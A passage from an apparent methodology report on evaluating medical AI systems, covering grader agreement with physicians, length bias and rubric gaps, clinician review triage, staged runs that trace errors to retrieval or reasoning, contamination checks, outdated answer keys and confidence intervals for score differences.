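F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the grader correctly gave that verdict, FP the times it gave it wrongly, and FN the times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". If answers meet 10 of 100 criteria, a grader that always returns "not met" gets 0.95 for "not met" and 0 for "met", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

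Zhao and colleagues checked their grader, gpt-oss-120b, on the 1,296 judgments that the three chief physicians had made for Med Evidence Bench. Its macro-F1 against the physicians' majority was 0.930, with a 95% interval of 0.915 to 0.945. Agreement varied with what the criterion tested:

| Stage of reasoning | Grader | Average physician |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
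| Critical-error check | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Evidence matching | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Recommendation | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Evidence application | 0.848 | 0.801 |

The grader, like the physicians, did worst on evidence application. The two columns use different references, so the grader's higher figures do not show that it marks better than a physician. The grader fell below the physicians only on the critical-error check, where a single wrong verdict can take away all the points for a case. The interval for that stage is wide, from 0.825 to 0.970.

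This validation did not cover the 852 written scenarios, which carry almost half of the benchmark's points, and all the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The grader model, gpt-oss-120b, also helped the physicians check the criteria, so if it has a medical fact wrong, that could affect both the rubric and the marking.

It matters that the answers came from one model, because some models' answers are harder to mark than others. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, physicians marked answers from 23 model runs. For the three models whose answers they agreed on most, agreement was low (a macro-F1 below 0.6) in 5% to 7% of cases. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it was low in more than 28%, often because a plausible answer did not explicitly state a threshold or a restriction on a drug. An applicability benchmark has to mark such drug restrictions.

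Graders on other benchmarks have done less well. Yan and colleagues' grader reached 0.76 on 50 cases, compared with 0.89 between two physicians. On HealthBench, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) measured 0.707 for the standard grader, GPT-4.1, against individual physicians' verdicts. A grader that does well on one kind of criterion may also not do well on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five graders in which even the best grader matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

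Builders should therefore check the grader's accuracy on the deciding criterion separately. If the grader is right about 90% of the time, about 100 answers are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 6 percentage points. Those answers should come from several systems and include many that meet the criterion and many that do not.

Evaluators should also keep the grader fixed and run it more than once. Hisada and colleagues found that 7.3% of verdicts changed when their grader marked the same answers again using the same criteria. Changing the grader can affect a score almost as much as changing the system. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report that their company's system scored 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference of 0.032 is close to the system's 0.037 lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians.

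### Longer answers and shared mistakes

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the open-ended cases. Scores rose by an average of 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. At that rate, about 1,300 extra characters would raise a score by as much as the gap between the two best systems on the laboratory reports.

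Longer answers may deserve part of their higher scores, because they can contain more good advice. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their correction for length as a check on the results. The correction subtracts 0.058 from the score for every 1,000 characters above the typical length and adds 0.058 for every 1,000 characters below it. It did not change the ranking on the laboratory reports, but on the written scenarios Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place. The correction is only approximate because it applies a slope estimated from two models to all ten.

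Long answers can also earn credit for applicability through generic warnings. A system could end every answer about blood pressure by warning that ACE inhibitors are unsafe in pregnancy and for people with narrowed kidney arteries. Under a loosely worded criterion, it would get credit in the man's case even if it had never found his scan. The criterion should require a statement about him, such as "his scan shows narrowing". In the paired version of the case, where his arteries are healthy, the system should be penalized if it uses the same warning to withhold the drug.

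A grader may also share the errors of the models it marks. If both have wrongly learned that losartan is a safe substitute for lisinopril in this patient, the grader will accept that recommendation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement with physicians does not rule out such biases, because a shared error may be too rare to lower average agreement. Naming losartan in the rubric prevents this error for that drug. A second grader from another developer helps to find other shared errors, although both graders may have learned the same mistake from similar texts.

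### Errors that nobody listed

A marker who follows a rubric checks only what the rubric's writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this misses by planting errors in answers and marking them again.

The researchers collected answers from OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench, LiveMedBench and HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' queries. Two models chose which of 13 types of error would fit each answer. Another model, without access to the benchmark's rubric, inserted one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Software and another model checked the edit, and the benchmark's usual grader then scored the original and edited answers against the rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, read 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change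 the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The two versions received the same score in 57.7% of pairs on HealthBench, 76.6% on LiveMedBench and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional. Sometimes the version with the error scored higher. The table gives the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, as it should.

| Planted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
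| All 13 types | 31.1% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Advice stretched to the wrong group | 20.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 8.9% | 3.6% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 11.5% | 5.8% |

Missed contraindications and overstretched advice are the errors closest to misjudged applicability. Rubrics caught missed contraindications more often than most other errors, probably because clinicians expect them, but still failed to catch more than two in five on HealthBench and about three in four on the other two benchmarks. The number of criteria also matters. HealthBench has about 11 per question, while HealthBench Professional has about 2. The main result on HealthBench was the same with two other graders, so the rubrics are mostly at fault.

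These percentages probably differ from the rate at which rubrics miss natural errors, because a model planted the errors in answers that nobody had checked for existing mistakes. Reviewers also disagreed about some types of error, such as an invented citation for a true claim. But every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold judged that it could change the patient's care, and the rubrics caught few errors of either type.

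The man's rubric has the same weakness. An answer that recommends 50 mg of amlodipine a day, ten times the usual starting dose, would still earn the points for choosing the drug. Clinicians can add a criterion for the dose, but they can't list every possible error.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. With added criteria describing their error types, the grader caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but it also often marked real studies as invented, especially recent ones. They also tested a program that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors, including many wrong doses. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and only a clinician's review could show how many of those were real mistakes. Such a program can pick out answers for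 a clinician to read, but it should not deduct points by itself.

### What still goes to a clinician

Clinicians cannot read every answer from every system, so benchmark builders have to decide in advance which answers clinicians will read. The selection below is a proposal.

1. Every answer in which the grader reports a dangerous error, because under the zero rule that verdict removes all the points.
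2. Every answer that recommends an action on neither the list of acceptable actions nor the list of dangerous ones. This is the main protection against errors that nobody foresaw, and it also brings in sound alternatives that the rubric should accept.
3. Every answer for which two graders from different developers disagree about the deciding criterion.
4. Every answer with a dose or threshold that a fact-checking program cannot confirm.
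5. A random sample of the remaining answers, drawn from every system and every patient group.

The random sample is essential because only it can reveal errors that every automated check missed. It also gives the fairest estimate of how often the graders are wrong on answers that clinicians would otherwise never see.

Suppose a system answers the 541 items from the earlier sample-size calculation. Hisada and colleagues' two graders disagreed on 14% of criteria. If graders disagreed on the deciding criterion at the same rate, a clinician would need to read about 76 answers. The clinician would also read a random tenth of the rest, about 47 answers. At five minutes each, these 123 answers would take about 10 hours, compared with 45 hours for all 541. The more dangerous errors, unlisted actions and doubtful doses a system produced, the longer the reading would take.

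The clinician should mark these answers without seeing the graders' verdicts, for the same reason that labels should come before any AI output. Ismail and colleagues also used their graders to check the clinician. If at least two of the three graders gave a different verdict from the clinician's on a criterion, the clinician reviewed it and made the final decision. This second review can catch a tired clinician's slip, but it should be blind, with some undisputed answers mixed in so that the clinician can't tell which verdicts are disputed.

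## Tracing errors to their causes

Suppose a system that searches medical guidelines recommends lisinopril for the 62-year-old man with narrowed kidney arteries. The rubric shows that the answer failed the deciding criterion, but to fix the problem, the developer also needs to know which part of the system caused the error.

| Step | How it can fail for this patient |
|---|---|
| Finding the source | The search returns advice on diet and blood pressure instead of the guideline on drugs |
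| Finding the passage | The system has the guideline but uses the list of first treatments and not the exclusions two pages later |
| Reading the record | The system overlooks the three-year-old scan report |
| Matching the rule to the patient | The system has the exclusion and the scan report but does not connect them |
| Choosing the action | The system rejects lisinopril and recommends losartan, which acts on the same hormone |

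Each kind of failure needs a different fix. For example, a better search engine won't help a system that overlooked the scan report. But a wrong answer rarely reveals its cause, because a system that never saw the exclusion and one that ignored it both recommend lisinopril. A tester can find the cause by doing part of the system's work and checking whether the answer improves.

### Five runs on the same items

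In the procedure proposed below, the tester runs every item five times with the same question, record, rubric and grader.

1. **No sources.** The system answers from what the model learned in training.
2. **Own retrieval.** The system searches its sources, as it would in real use.
3. **Right document.** The tester hands the system the guideline that the clinicians used for the label.
4. **Right passage.** The tester hands over only the recommendation, its patient group and its exclusions.
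5. **Right passage and deciding facts.** The tester also points out the entries in the record that decided the label, such as the scan report.

The last three are supplied-evidence tests, in which the search cannot be at fault. The percentages here are invented:

| Run | Correct | Gain | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 60% | | |
| Own retrieval | 68% | 8 points | The benefit of the sources in real use |
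| Right document | 80% | 12 points | Failures to find the source |
| Right passage | 86% | 6 points | Failures to find the passage |
| Right passage and deciding facts | 95% | 9 points | Facts missed in the record |

In real use, this system loses 32 points. Of these, 12 come from errors in finding the source, 6 from errors in finding the passage, and 9 from errors in reading the record. The remaining 5 come from answers that are still wrong when the system has everything it needs. A developer with these results should work on the search first.

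The applicability labels can be used to divide the last 5 points by cause. The tester asks the system for a label ("applies", "does not apply" and so on) as well as an action. If the label is wrong, the system failed to match the rule to the patient, and if the label is right but the drug is wrong, it failed to choose the right action. Some of these answers may be correct, with the mistake in the answer key or the marking, so a clinician should read all of them, about 27 in a benchmark of 541 items.

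Pointing out a fact also hints that it matters, so part of the 9-point gain may come from help with matching. To reduce the hint, the tester can point out five entries, only one of which decides the case.

A system can also change its answer by chance. Normand and colleagues ran their medication reviewer ten times on each patient and scored every run from 0 to 1. For the typical patient, the best and worst runs differed by 0.53. Each condition needs several runs because a tester who runs it only once could mistake this variation for a real gain.

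### Why the split depends on the order

An item can fail for two reasons at once. Suppose the last run corrected 9 items in every hundred, and for 4 of those 9 the search had missed the guideline and the system had also overlooked the scan report. Supplying the guideline did not correct these 4 items. The system got them right only when the tester pointed out the scan report, so all 4 count as reading failures in the split.

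If the tester had pointed out the facts at the start, while the system still did its own searching, the same four items would have stayed wrong until the guideline arrived. The split would then count them as search failures:

| | Finding the source | Finding the passage | Reading the record | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts pointed out last | 12 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Facts pointed out first | 16 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

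Both rows describe the same system with the same errors. One extra run, in which the system uses its own retrieval but has the deciding facts pointed out, reveals the overlap. In this example it would score 73%, a gain of 5 points instead of 9, so the result for reading the record is best reported as 5 to 9 points.

The two kinds of help can also overlap because either would be enough, in which case the one given first gets the credit. For example, once the system knows about the narrowed arteries, it may search for them by name and find the exclusion without further help.

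### When the tester supplies the right guidance

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) did something close to the first four runs in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. Their source was BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with a long article on each condition. Seven of Google's Gemini models wrote management plans for 3,200 patient scenarios. An automated grader compared each plan with the guidance and gave it one of four grades. Only the top grade counted as following the guidance, and it also allowed equivalent alternatives, such as another drug of the same class.

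| What the model had | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Up to five articles it chose by title | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| The right article | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The right excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 11.1 points when it chose its own articles. The losses came almost equally from failing to find the article (3.5), failing to find the relevant part (3.8) and failing to use it correctly (3.8). The weaker model lost 26.8 points, and still lost about half of them when it had the right excerpt. Better retrieval would therefore recover a larger share of the stronger model's losses. Ordinary web search barely helped the weaker model, which scored 71.9% with it.

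This study also contains a real example of the order effect. In another condition, the models chose condensed excerpts themselves instead of whole articles, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.3%. Supplying the right source therefore raised its score by 3.5 points when it read whole articles but by 4.9 points when it read excerpts.

The search logs show that Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right article for 97.3% of the treatment scenarios but only 56.1% of those that asked for possible diagnoses, where the symptoms could fit many conditions. Choosing more articles made the right one more likely to be included, but the extra articles competed with it, and scores stopped improving after about three.

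With the right excerpt, 3.83% of the stronger model's answers still departed from the guidance, and with the whole article 7.61% did. Gemini 3.8 Flash then sorted these departures into four patterns:

| Pattern | With the excerpt | With the whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a first treatment or main test | 1.01% | 1.49% |
| Postponed something urgent | 1.04% | 1.58% |
| Misapplied a patient group, threshold or exclusion | 0.82% | 1.99% |
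| Left out a secondary check | 0.96% | 2.55% |

The third pattern is closest to misjudged applicability, and it more than doubled when the model had to find the relevant branch in a full article. In one scenario, a patient may have had joint pain from Lyme disease for more than four weeks. The guidance limits the confirmatory test at that stage to one type of antibody. The model followed this limit when it was given the excerpt, but ordered tests for two types when it was given the whole article.

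An excerpt can also leave out something the answer needs. In a scenario about Crohn's disease, the model had the section on tests and ordered all the right ones, but missed the antibiotics that appear only in the treatment section. Testers should therefore have a clinician confirm that the "right passage" they prepare is enough to answer the question.

The 3.83% does not estimate how often a model misapplies a rule to a real patient, because real patients should be harder than the test scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash turned each article into structured records, then wrote the scenarios and marking criteria from those records. The "right excerpt" was the same kind of record, so each patient matched a branch of the text given to the model being tested. The scenarios were also short, with no cluttered patient record to search, and specialist clinicians did not check them individually.

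The grader also makes mistakes. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared it with physicians on 200 plans, and it rejected 8 of the 158 that the physicians had accepted, or 5.1%. If it wrongly rejected answers written with the right excerpt at the same rate, those false alarms alone could produce a figure as high as 3.83%. It also accepted 13 of the 42 plans that the physicians had faulted, so the true figure could instead be higher. The researchers had adjusted the grader on these same 200 plans, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is.

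The system also has to retrieve the right edition of a document. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave models an outdated edition, or one for another region, and every model did worse than with no source. For a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years, the American edition recommends a statin, while the international edition, which follows British guidance, does not. A tester should record which edition the system retrieved and count the wrong one as a failure to find the source.

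### Cases where the right document is not enough

Lee and colleagues tried 15 search methods for finding the case report that each OGCareBench question came from, and most ranked the right report first less than half the time. But models also made many errors when the researchers gave them that report.

GPT-5.1 sorted these remaining errors, and people spot-checked the results. For four leading general models, more than 40% of the errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question. Typically, the model combined several treatments or added later steps when the question asked for the single best next step. The most common error in MedGemma, a smaller medical model, was failing to extract or use the answer in the report (35.3% of errors).

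Some of these errors have more to do with how answers were marked than with medical reasoning. An answer counted as wrong if it included the right action but did not make it the main recommendation, even though a doctor could still act on it safely. The right answer was also what one medical team had done for an unusual patient, so a different sound choice would have counted as wrong.

Supplying a whole document can even do harm. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) asked three small models 59 questions about American prevention guidelines.

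| Model | No sources | Whole document | Three retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 54% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% | 47% | 54% |

All three models did better with passages from an ordinary search than with the whole document. In the five-run procedure, scores would then fall between the run with the system's own retrieval and the run with the right document. The tester should report this drop, because it shows that the system has trouble with long documents. With only 59 questions, though, the differences for Qwen amount to a few answers.

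### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system might recommend amlodipine to the man with narrowed kidney arteries because its model tends to recommend it. The answer would be correct in every run even if the search never found the exclusion, so the runs would not reveal the search failure.

Sivakumar and colleagues look for such cases by checking two things about each answer. Software tests whether the retrieved passages contain the correct answer, by looking for the same words or a similar meaning. A language model then rates how closely the system's answer follows those passages. Together, the checks sort answers into four groups:

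- The search found the answer and the system used it.
- The search found the answer and the system ignored it.
- The search missed the answer, but the system answered as if the passages supported it. Sivakumar and colleagues call this a lucky guess.
- The search missed the answer, and the system did not lean on the irrelevant passages.

Lucky guesses made up 33.9% of the answers, which matches 20 of the 59 guideline questions. The software may have mistaken some answers for guesses because the passage made the same point in very different words. The models are also small and old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current systems. But the check takes little effort, and an applicability benchmark can make it more exact by testing whether the retrieved text includes the exclusion that decided the label.

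### What condition filtering adds

Another way to study one step is to switch off the part of the system that performs it. Parekh and colleagues did this with their graph-based system, which blocks a link between two medical facts if the patient doesn't meet one of the link's conditions. The system answered 82 of the 100 CondMedQA questions correctly with this filter on, and 57 with it off and everything else unchanged.

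Part of this gain may have little to do with patients' conditions. The filter also raised the score from 72.5% to 86.8% on MedHopQA, a set of 400 general medical questions that require combining several facts. Parekh and colleagues included these questions as a comparison for the conditional ones, and the gain was smaller but still large. Closing links may have helped here by removing irrelevant facts that would distract the model.

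The main limit of the test is that every system received the right documents. If a search found the necessary documents for only 60% of the questions, and the others were answered wrong, the system would get only about 49% correct even with the filter (0.60 × 82%). The questions also state the deciding fact in a single sentence, so the system never has to find it in a record. The result is evidence that filtering helps a system match a rule to a patient when the system is given both the rule and the deciding fact.

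The gain is also less certain for other models. The 82% came from GPT-5.2. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full system scored 52%, against 47% for ordinary retrieval with the same documents. Some of CondMedQA's questions also have faulty answer keys, so a few of the 100 answers may have been wrongly marked correct or incorrect.

### The 178 errors in the English study

Normand and colleagues' study in English primary care provides the strongest evidence that misapplied knowledge causes most errors with real patients. One clinician judged the model's reviews of 277 patients in stages.

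| Question | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model notice that something needed to change? | 206 with a problem | Yes in 206 |
| Did it identify all the problems and raise no false ones? | The same 206 | Yes in 121 |
| Did it propose the right change? | Those 121 | Yes in 71, partly in 46, no in 4 |
| Did it leave patients alone if nothing needed to change? | 71 without a problem | Yes in 59 |

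The model handled 130 of 277 patients (46.9%) entirely correctly, 71 with a problem and 59 without one. It flagged every patient who had a problem, but it often misidentified the problem or the solution.

Normand and colleagues then sorted 178 errors by cause:

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Stopping methotrexate without asking the specialist, which could bring back a serious illness |
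| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Missing a chance to stop unneeded drugs in a patient with a short life expectancy |
| Misunderstanding British practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of one drug as an accidental duplicate |
| Reaching the right goal by an unsafe route | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing the dose gradually |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Stating that a brand of heart drug contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots |

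They call the 153 errors in the first four rows (86% of the total) contextual. They conclude that larger knowledge bases and better search will not fix the main failures.

Their study cannot support that conclusion on its own, because the model could not look anything up in the British drug reference or in guidelines. Normand and colleagues performed the equivalent of only the first of the five runs. A retrieved passage might have prevented some of the errors they call contextual. For example, the model recommended ramipril for a patient with high readings at the clinic, without confirming them by monitoring at home. This counts as an unsafe route, but British guidance asks for that confirmation, and a system that had retrieved the passage might have followed it.

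The 30 errors about British practice could also be counted as missing knowledge, since Normand and colleagues describe them as a "gap in base knowledge". Adding them to the 25 factual errors gives 55 of 178, which raises the share due to missing knowledge from 14% to 31%.

That may go too far. Nineteen of the 30 errors concerned duplicate prescriptions, and the model's instructions had already explained that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose. The model had this information but misapplied it. If only the other 11 errors count as missing knowledge, the share is 20%. However, the largest category includes 9 errors in which the model failed to notice a safety problem, such as a patient taking methotrexate without the folic acid that should accompany it. These could also be gaps in knowledge, and counting them as such would add 5 percentage points to either figure.

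The instructions themselves may have caused some errors. They asked for specific actions and ruled out vague advice and referral without a stated action. In 54 of the 178 errors, the clinician thought the model should have gathered information before acting. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their demand for decisiveness may have contributed to the overconfidence.

Other errors may come from gaps in the coded record that careful reading could not have filled. Anchoring may also have affected the clinician's judgments, and a second clinician might have sorted the errors differently.

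Even if all 30 errors about British practice and the 9 missed safety problems count as missing knowledge, 114 of the 178 errors (64%) are still contextual. The ratio of contextual to factual errors would fall, however, from about six to one to less than two to one. Researchers would have to test the model again on the same patients, with the right passages supplied, to learn how many of the 114 errors a good source would prevent.

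A clinician estimated that if a doctor had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the errors would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. One error could have caused severe harm, when the model advised stopping verapamil immediately without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate.

### Two explanations for the errors in LiveMedBench

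Yan and colleagues reach conclusions about LiveMedBench that seem to conflict. In their error analysis, they attribute most failures to poor use of context, but in their introduction they attribute failures on recent cases to gaps in knowledge, because models regained much of the lost score when given access to sources.

The researchers analyzed the 100 lowest-scoring cases of each of six models. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the physician's original advice and described in a sentence why the model had failed. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into types. Neglect of the patient's details accounted for 35 to 48 cases per model, guidelines applied too broadly for 22 to 32, and gaps in knowledge for 0 to 17.

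These counts need some caution because those for two of the models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-14B, add up to 123 and 133 instead of 100. The highest count for each of the two main error types comes from one of these two models. Among the other four, neglect of details ranges from 35 to 43, and overbroad use of guidelines from 22 to 29.

GPT-4.1 also had to guess at causes from the text of the answers. If an answer ignores a patient's pregnancy, the model that wrote it may have overlooked the pregnancy or may not have known that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy. The instructions to GPT-4.1 gave one example of a cause, a model that "failed to account for the patient's pregnancy contraindication", which could have steered it towards attributing errors to missed context.

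The evidence for missing knowledge comes from a separate test in which Yan and colleagues ran the models on cases from January 2026, with and without a search of medical sources. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | All cases, no sources | January 2026, no sources | January 2026, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.23 | 36.84 | 37.17 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.28 | 24.21 | 27.39 |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.61 | 24.54 | 25.21 |
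| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.03 | 23.24 | 24.18 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.46 | 16.19 | 20.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.45 | 8.68 | 15.47 |

All six models scored lower on the recent cases. Search recovered at least half of the drop for five of them, but only about a seventh for GPT-5.2.

Missing knowledge seems to explain much of the drop of 1 to 7 points on recent cases. But GPT-5.2 still lost about 63 of the 100 available points on those cases when it could search, and the test does not show why. Poor use of context may account for a good part of that loss. So may failed searches, because the models received whatever the search returned, and omissions, because GPT-5.2 failed about half of the criteria for completeness. Yan and colleagues could have ruled out failed searches as a cause by also supplying the right passages.

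### Sorting thousands of errors

For each item, the tester records in which of the five runs the system was usually right. For most errors, the pattern suggests the cause.

| Runs in which the answer was right | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every run from the right document on, but not with own retrieval | The search missed the source |
| Every run from the right passage on | The system had the document but missed the passage |
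| Only the run with the deciding facts pointed out | The system missed a fact in the record |
| None, and the label was wrong | The system failed to match the rule to the patient |
| None, but the label was right | The system chose the wrong action |
| The run without sources, but not the run with own retrieval | The retrieved sources misled the system |

A spreadsheet can apply these rules to thousands of items. Some items will have irregular patterns, such as a right answer with the whole document but a wrong one with the passage. The tester should repeat those runs in case the difference was due to chance, and then check whether the passage left something out.

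The pattern shows which step failed, but developers often want more detail, such as whether most of the facts a system missed were in old scan reports or in the medication list. Somebody has to read the answers to find out, and when there are thousands, a language model has to do most of the reading. Stage scores like those of Med Evidence Bench are an alternative, though a low score at one stage can result from a failure at an earlier one.

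The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Two clinicians read about 200 wrong answers and write a definition of each type of error, with an example of every type so that no single example steers the sorting.
2. They decide how to treat an answer with several errors. Lee and colleagues allow one main type and one secondary type, which keeps the totals clear.
3. The language model sorts all the wrong answers. For each one, it quotes the sentence that contains the error and the entry in the record or source that shows it to be wrong.
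4. The clinicians sort a random sample from every type without seeing the model's choice.
5. The tester publishes the agreement for each type and uses the sample to correct the totals.

The correction can change the result noticeably. Suppose the model sorts 1,000 errors and labels 600 as contextual. Clinicians check 100 of these and agree with 80. They also check 100 of the other 400 errors and find that 15 are contextual. The corrected number of contextual errors is 600 × 0.80 + 400 × 0.15, or 540.

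The model and the clinicians can agree on a cause and both be wrong, because clinicians who read only the answer also have to infer it. The runs can test their conclusion. If a system missed a fact in the record, pointing out that fact should correct the answer. If the model and the clinicians attribute 200 errors to missed facts and pointing them out corrects only 90, missed facts don't fully explain the other 110, and the tester should look again at how the system matched the rule to the patient.

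## Judging how far a score can be trusted

Suppose a company tells a hospital that its system answered 74% of 541 items about real patients correctly, and that its nearest rival managed 70%. The hospital must decide what these scores mean for its own patients. More of this judgment now falls to US hospitals. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled looser oversight of some decision-support software, leaving developers and health systems with more responsibility for safety.

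### Contamination and age

A model trained on the test items can repeat the answers without working them out. The usual sign is a lower score on new items than on old ones. Yan and colleagues built LiveMedBench to check for this. Their software collects new cases every week from four online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions. For each of 38 models, they compared the score on all 2,756 cases with the score on cases posted after the model's training data ended, or after its release if the developer had not disclosed that date. Scores were lower on the later cases for 32 models (84%), and Kimi-K2 had the largest drop, at 3.99 points.

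Yan and colleagues attribute the falls in score to leaked items and to medical knowledge that the models lacked. The recent cases may also have been harder, because the mix of diseases changes each week. Harder cases would lower nearly all the models' scores together, so 32 falls are much weaker evidence than 32 separate experiments would be. Chance also affects the average score. If scores on single cases have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 300 recent cases has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the largest fall.

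However, the comparison also understates any real gap, because the full set includes the recent cases. If a share s of the cases is recent, then

gap between old and recent cases = fall / (1 − s)

With a quarter of the cases recent, a fall of 3 points means a gap of 4.

A better test compares two models whose training data ended at different times. The scores here are invented:

| Model | Cases from 2024 | Cases from 2025 | Fall |
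|---|---|---|---|
| Training data up to the end of 2024 | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Training data up to the end of 2025 | 44 | 42 | 2 |

The newer model could have seen cases from both years, so its 2-point fall suggests that the 2025 cases are harder. The older model fell 4 points more, perhaps because 2024 cases had leaked into its training data or because it never learned newer medicine. Giving models current guidelines helps separate these causes, because guidelines supply missing knowledge but not memorized answers. In Yan and colleagues' search experiment, most models regained at least half of what they had lost on recent cases, so missing knowledge probably explains part of the fall.

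New cases may also end up in the training data of later models. A case from January 2026 is new to a model trained on data up to 2025, but may not be new to one trained in summer 2026. The cases come from websites, so a system that searches the web during the test might find the physician's original reply. A hospital should ask when the training data ended, whether web search was on, and what the system scored on only the cases dated after its training data ended.

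### Shortcuts that dates do not reveal

A tester can also remove the information that a question depends on and see whether the score drops. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 this way, using questions that pair a short case with a medical image. Clinicians picked out 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. The table gives GPT-5's results on these and on a smaller set of 40.

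| What the researchers changed | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffled the answer options, with no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffled the answer options, with the image | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Swapped the image for one that fits a wrong option (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Guessing among five options gives 20%, so GPT-5 was relying on the wording of the questions or on memory. The evidence from shuffling the answer options is weaker. Gu and colleagues attribute the 10-question drop without images to learned patterns in the options, but suggest that the 8-question rise with images may be random.

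The swapped images resemble paired cases, because changing one fact about the patient changes the right answer. GPT-5 often failed to change its answer, although Gu and colleagues note that some new images may have been harder to read. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer. Refusals counted as failures, but a doctor without the scan should refuse too.

All six models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the test is easy to repeat on the version a hospital would buy. For the 62-year-old man, the tester would remove every trace of his narrowed kidney arteries from the record, which would make lisinopril a reasonable choice. A system that still rejects it because of his arteries was probably trained on the case.

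### Labels that expire

An answer key that was right when clinicians wrote it can become wrong when medical advice changes, as the WHO's advice on HIV treatment for young children did. If the key isn't updated, systems get the mark for outdated answers instead of current ones, and the total score doesn't show this. *OpenMedEval*, a test of 172 open models on medical examination questions, lists changing knowledge among its limitations and calls for regular re-evaluation.

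Adding new cases to a benchmark does not update the old ones. LiveMedBench includes cases from as far back as January 2023. Its software checked each physician's advice against medical evidence when the case was added, but that advice can go out of date afterwards.

Dated sources show which labels to redo when a guideline changes. Zhao and colleagues link each claim in Med Evidence Bench to its source, and with similar links builders can compare the old and new passages behind every affected criterion. If the passage is unchanged, they update only the date. If a threshold has moved, they relabel only the patients it affects. For example, if the systolic threshold for treating high blood pressure drops from 140 to 130 mmHg, a patient at 135 needs a new label but a patient at 160 does not. If the guideline has withdrawn the recommendation, clinicians relabel every item that depends on it.

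Relabeling only the items whose rules have changed is much less work than starting again. Suppose the 541 items are spread evenly over 40 rules and a new edition changes two of them. About 27 items would need new labels. If three clinicians each spent ten minutes per item, this would take about 14 hours in total, compared with 270 hours for the full set. The builders then have to mark every system's saved answers again, because scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

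Builders can instead judge each case by the guideline in force on the day of the visit. These labels stay correct when guidelines change, but the system must be given the date of the visit, or it will lose marks for giving today's advice. A reviewer should ask which approach the benchmark takes and when somebody last checked the labels.

### Whether the result would come out the same again

A single run can mislead because a model can vary widely from run to run, as in the English medication study. Many evaluations still use only one run. Zhao and colleagues submitted each item once. *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks* kept one answer to each of 200 questions and repeated only 10 of them. Consistent answers can still be wrong. The editorial *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* describes a study in which GPT-5 staged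 cancers from 552 scan reports. Repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, but only 82.1% of the stages were correct.

The company's lead of 4 points also needs an interval of its own. Suppose its system got 400 of the 541 items right and the rival got 380. If different patients had made up each system's test, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.6 to 9.0 points, and the lead could easily be chance. But both systems answered the same items, so a reviewer can look at the items on which they differed:

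| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Company's system right** | 365 | 35 |
| **Company's system wrong** | 15 | 126 |

difference = (35 − 15) / 541 = 3.7 points

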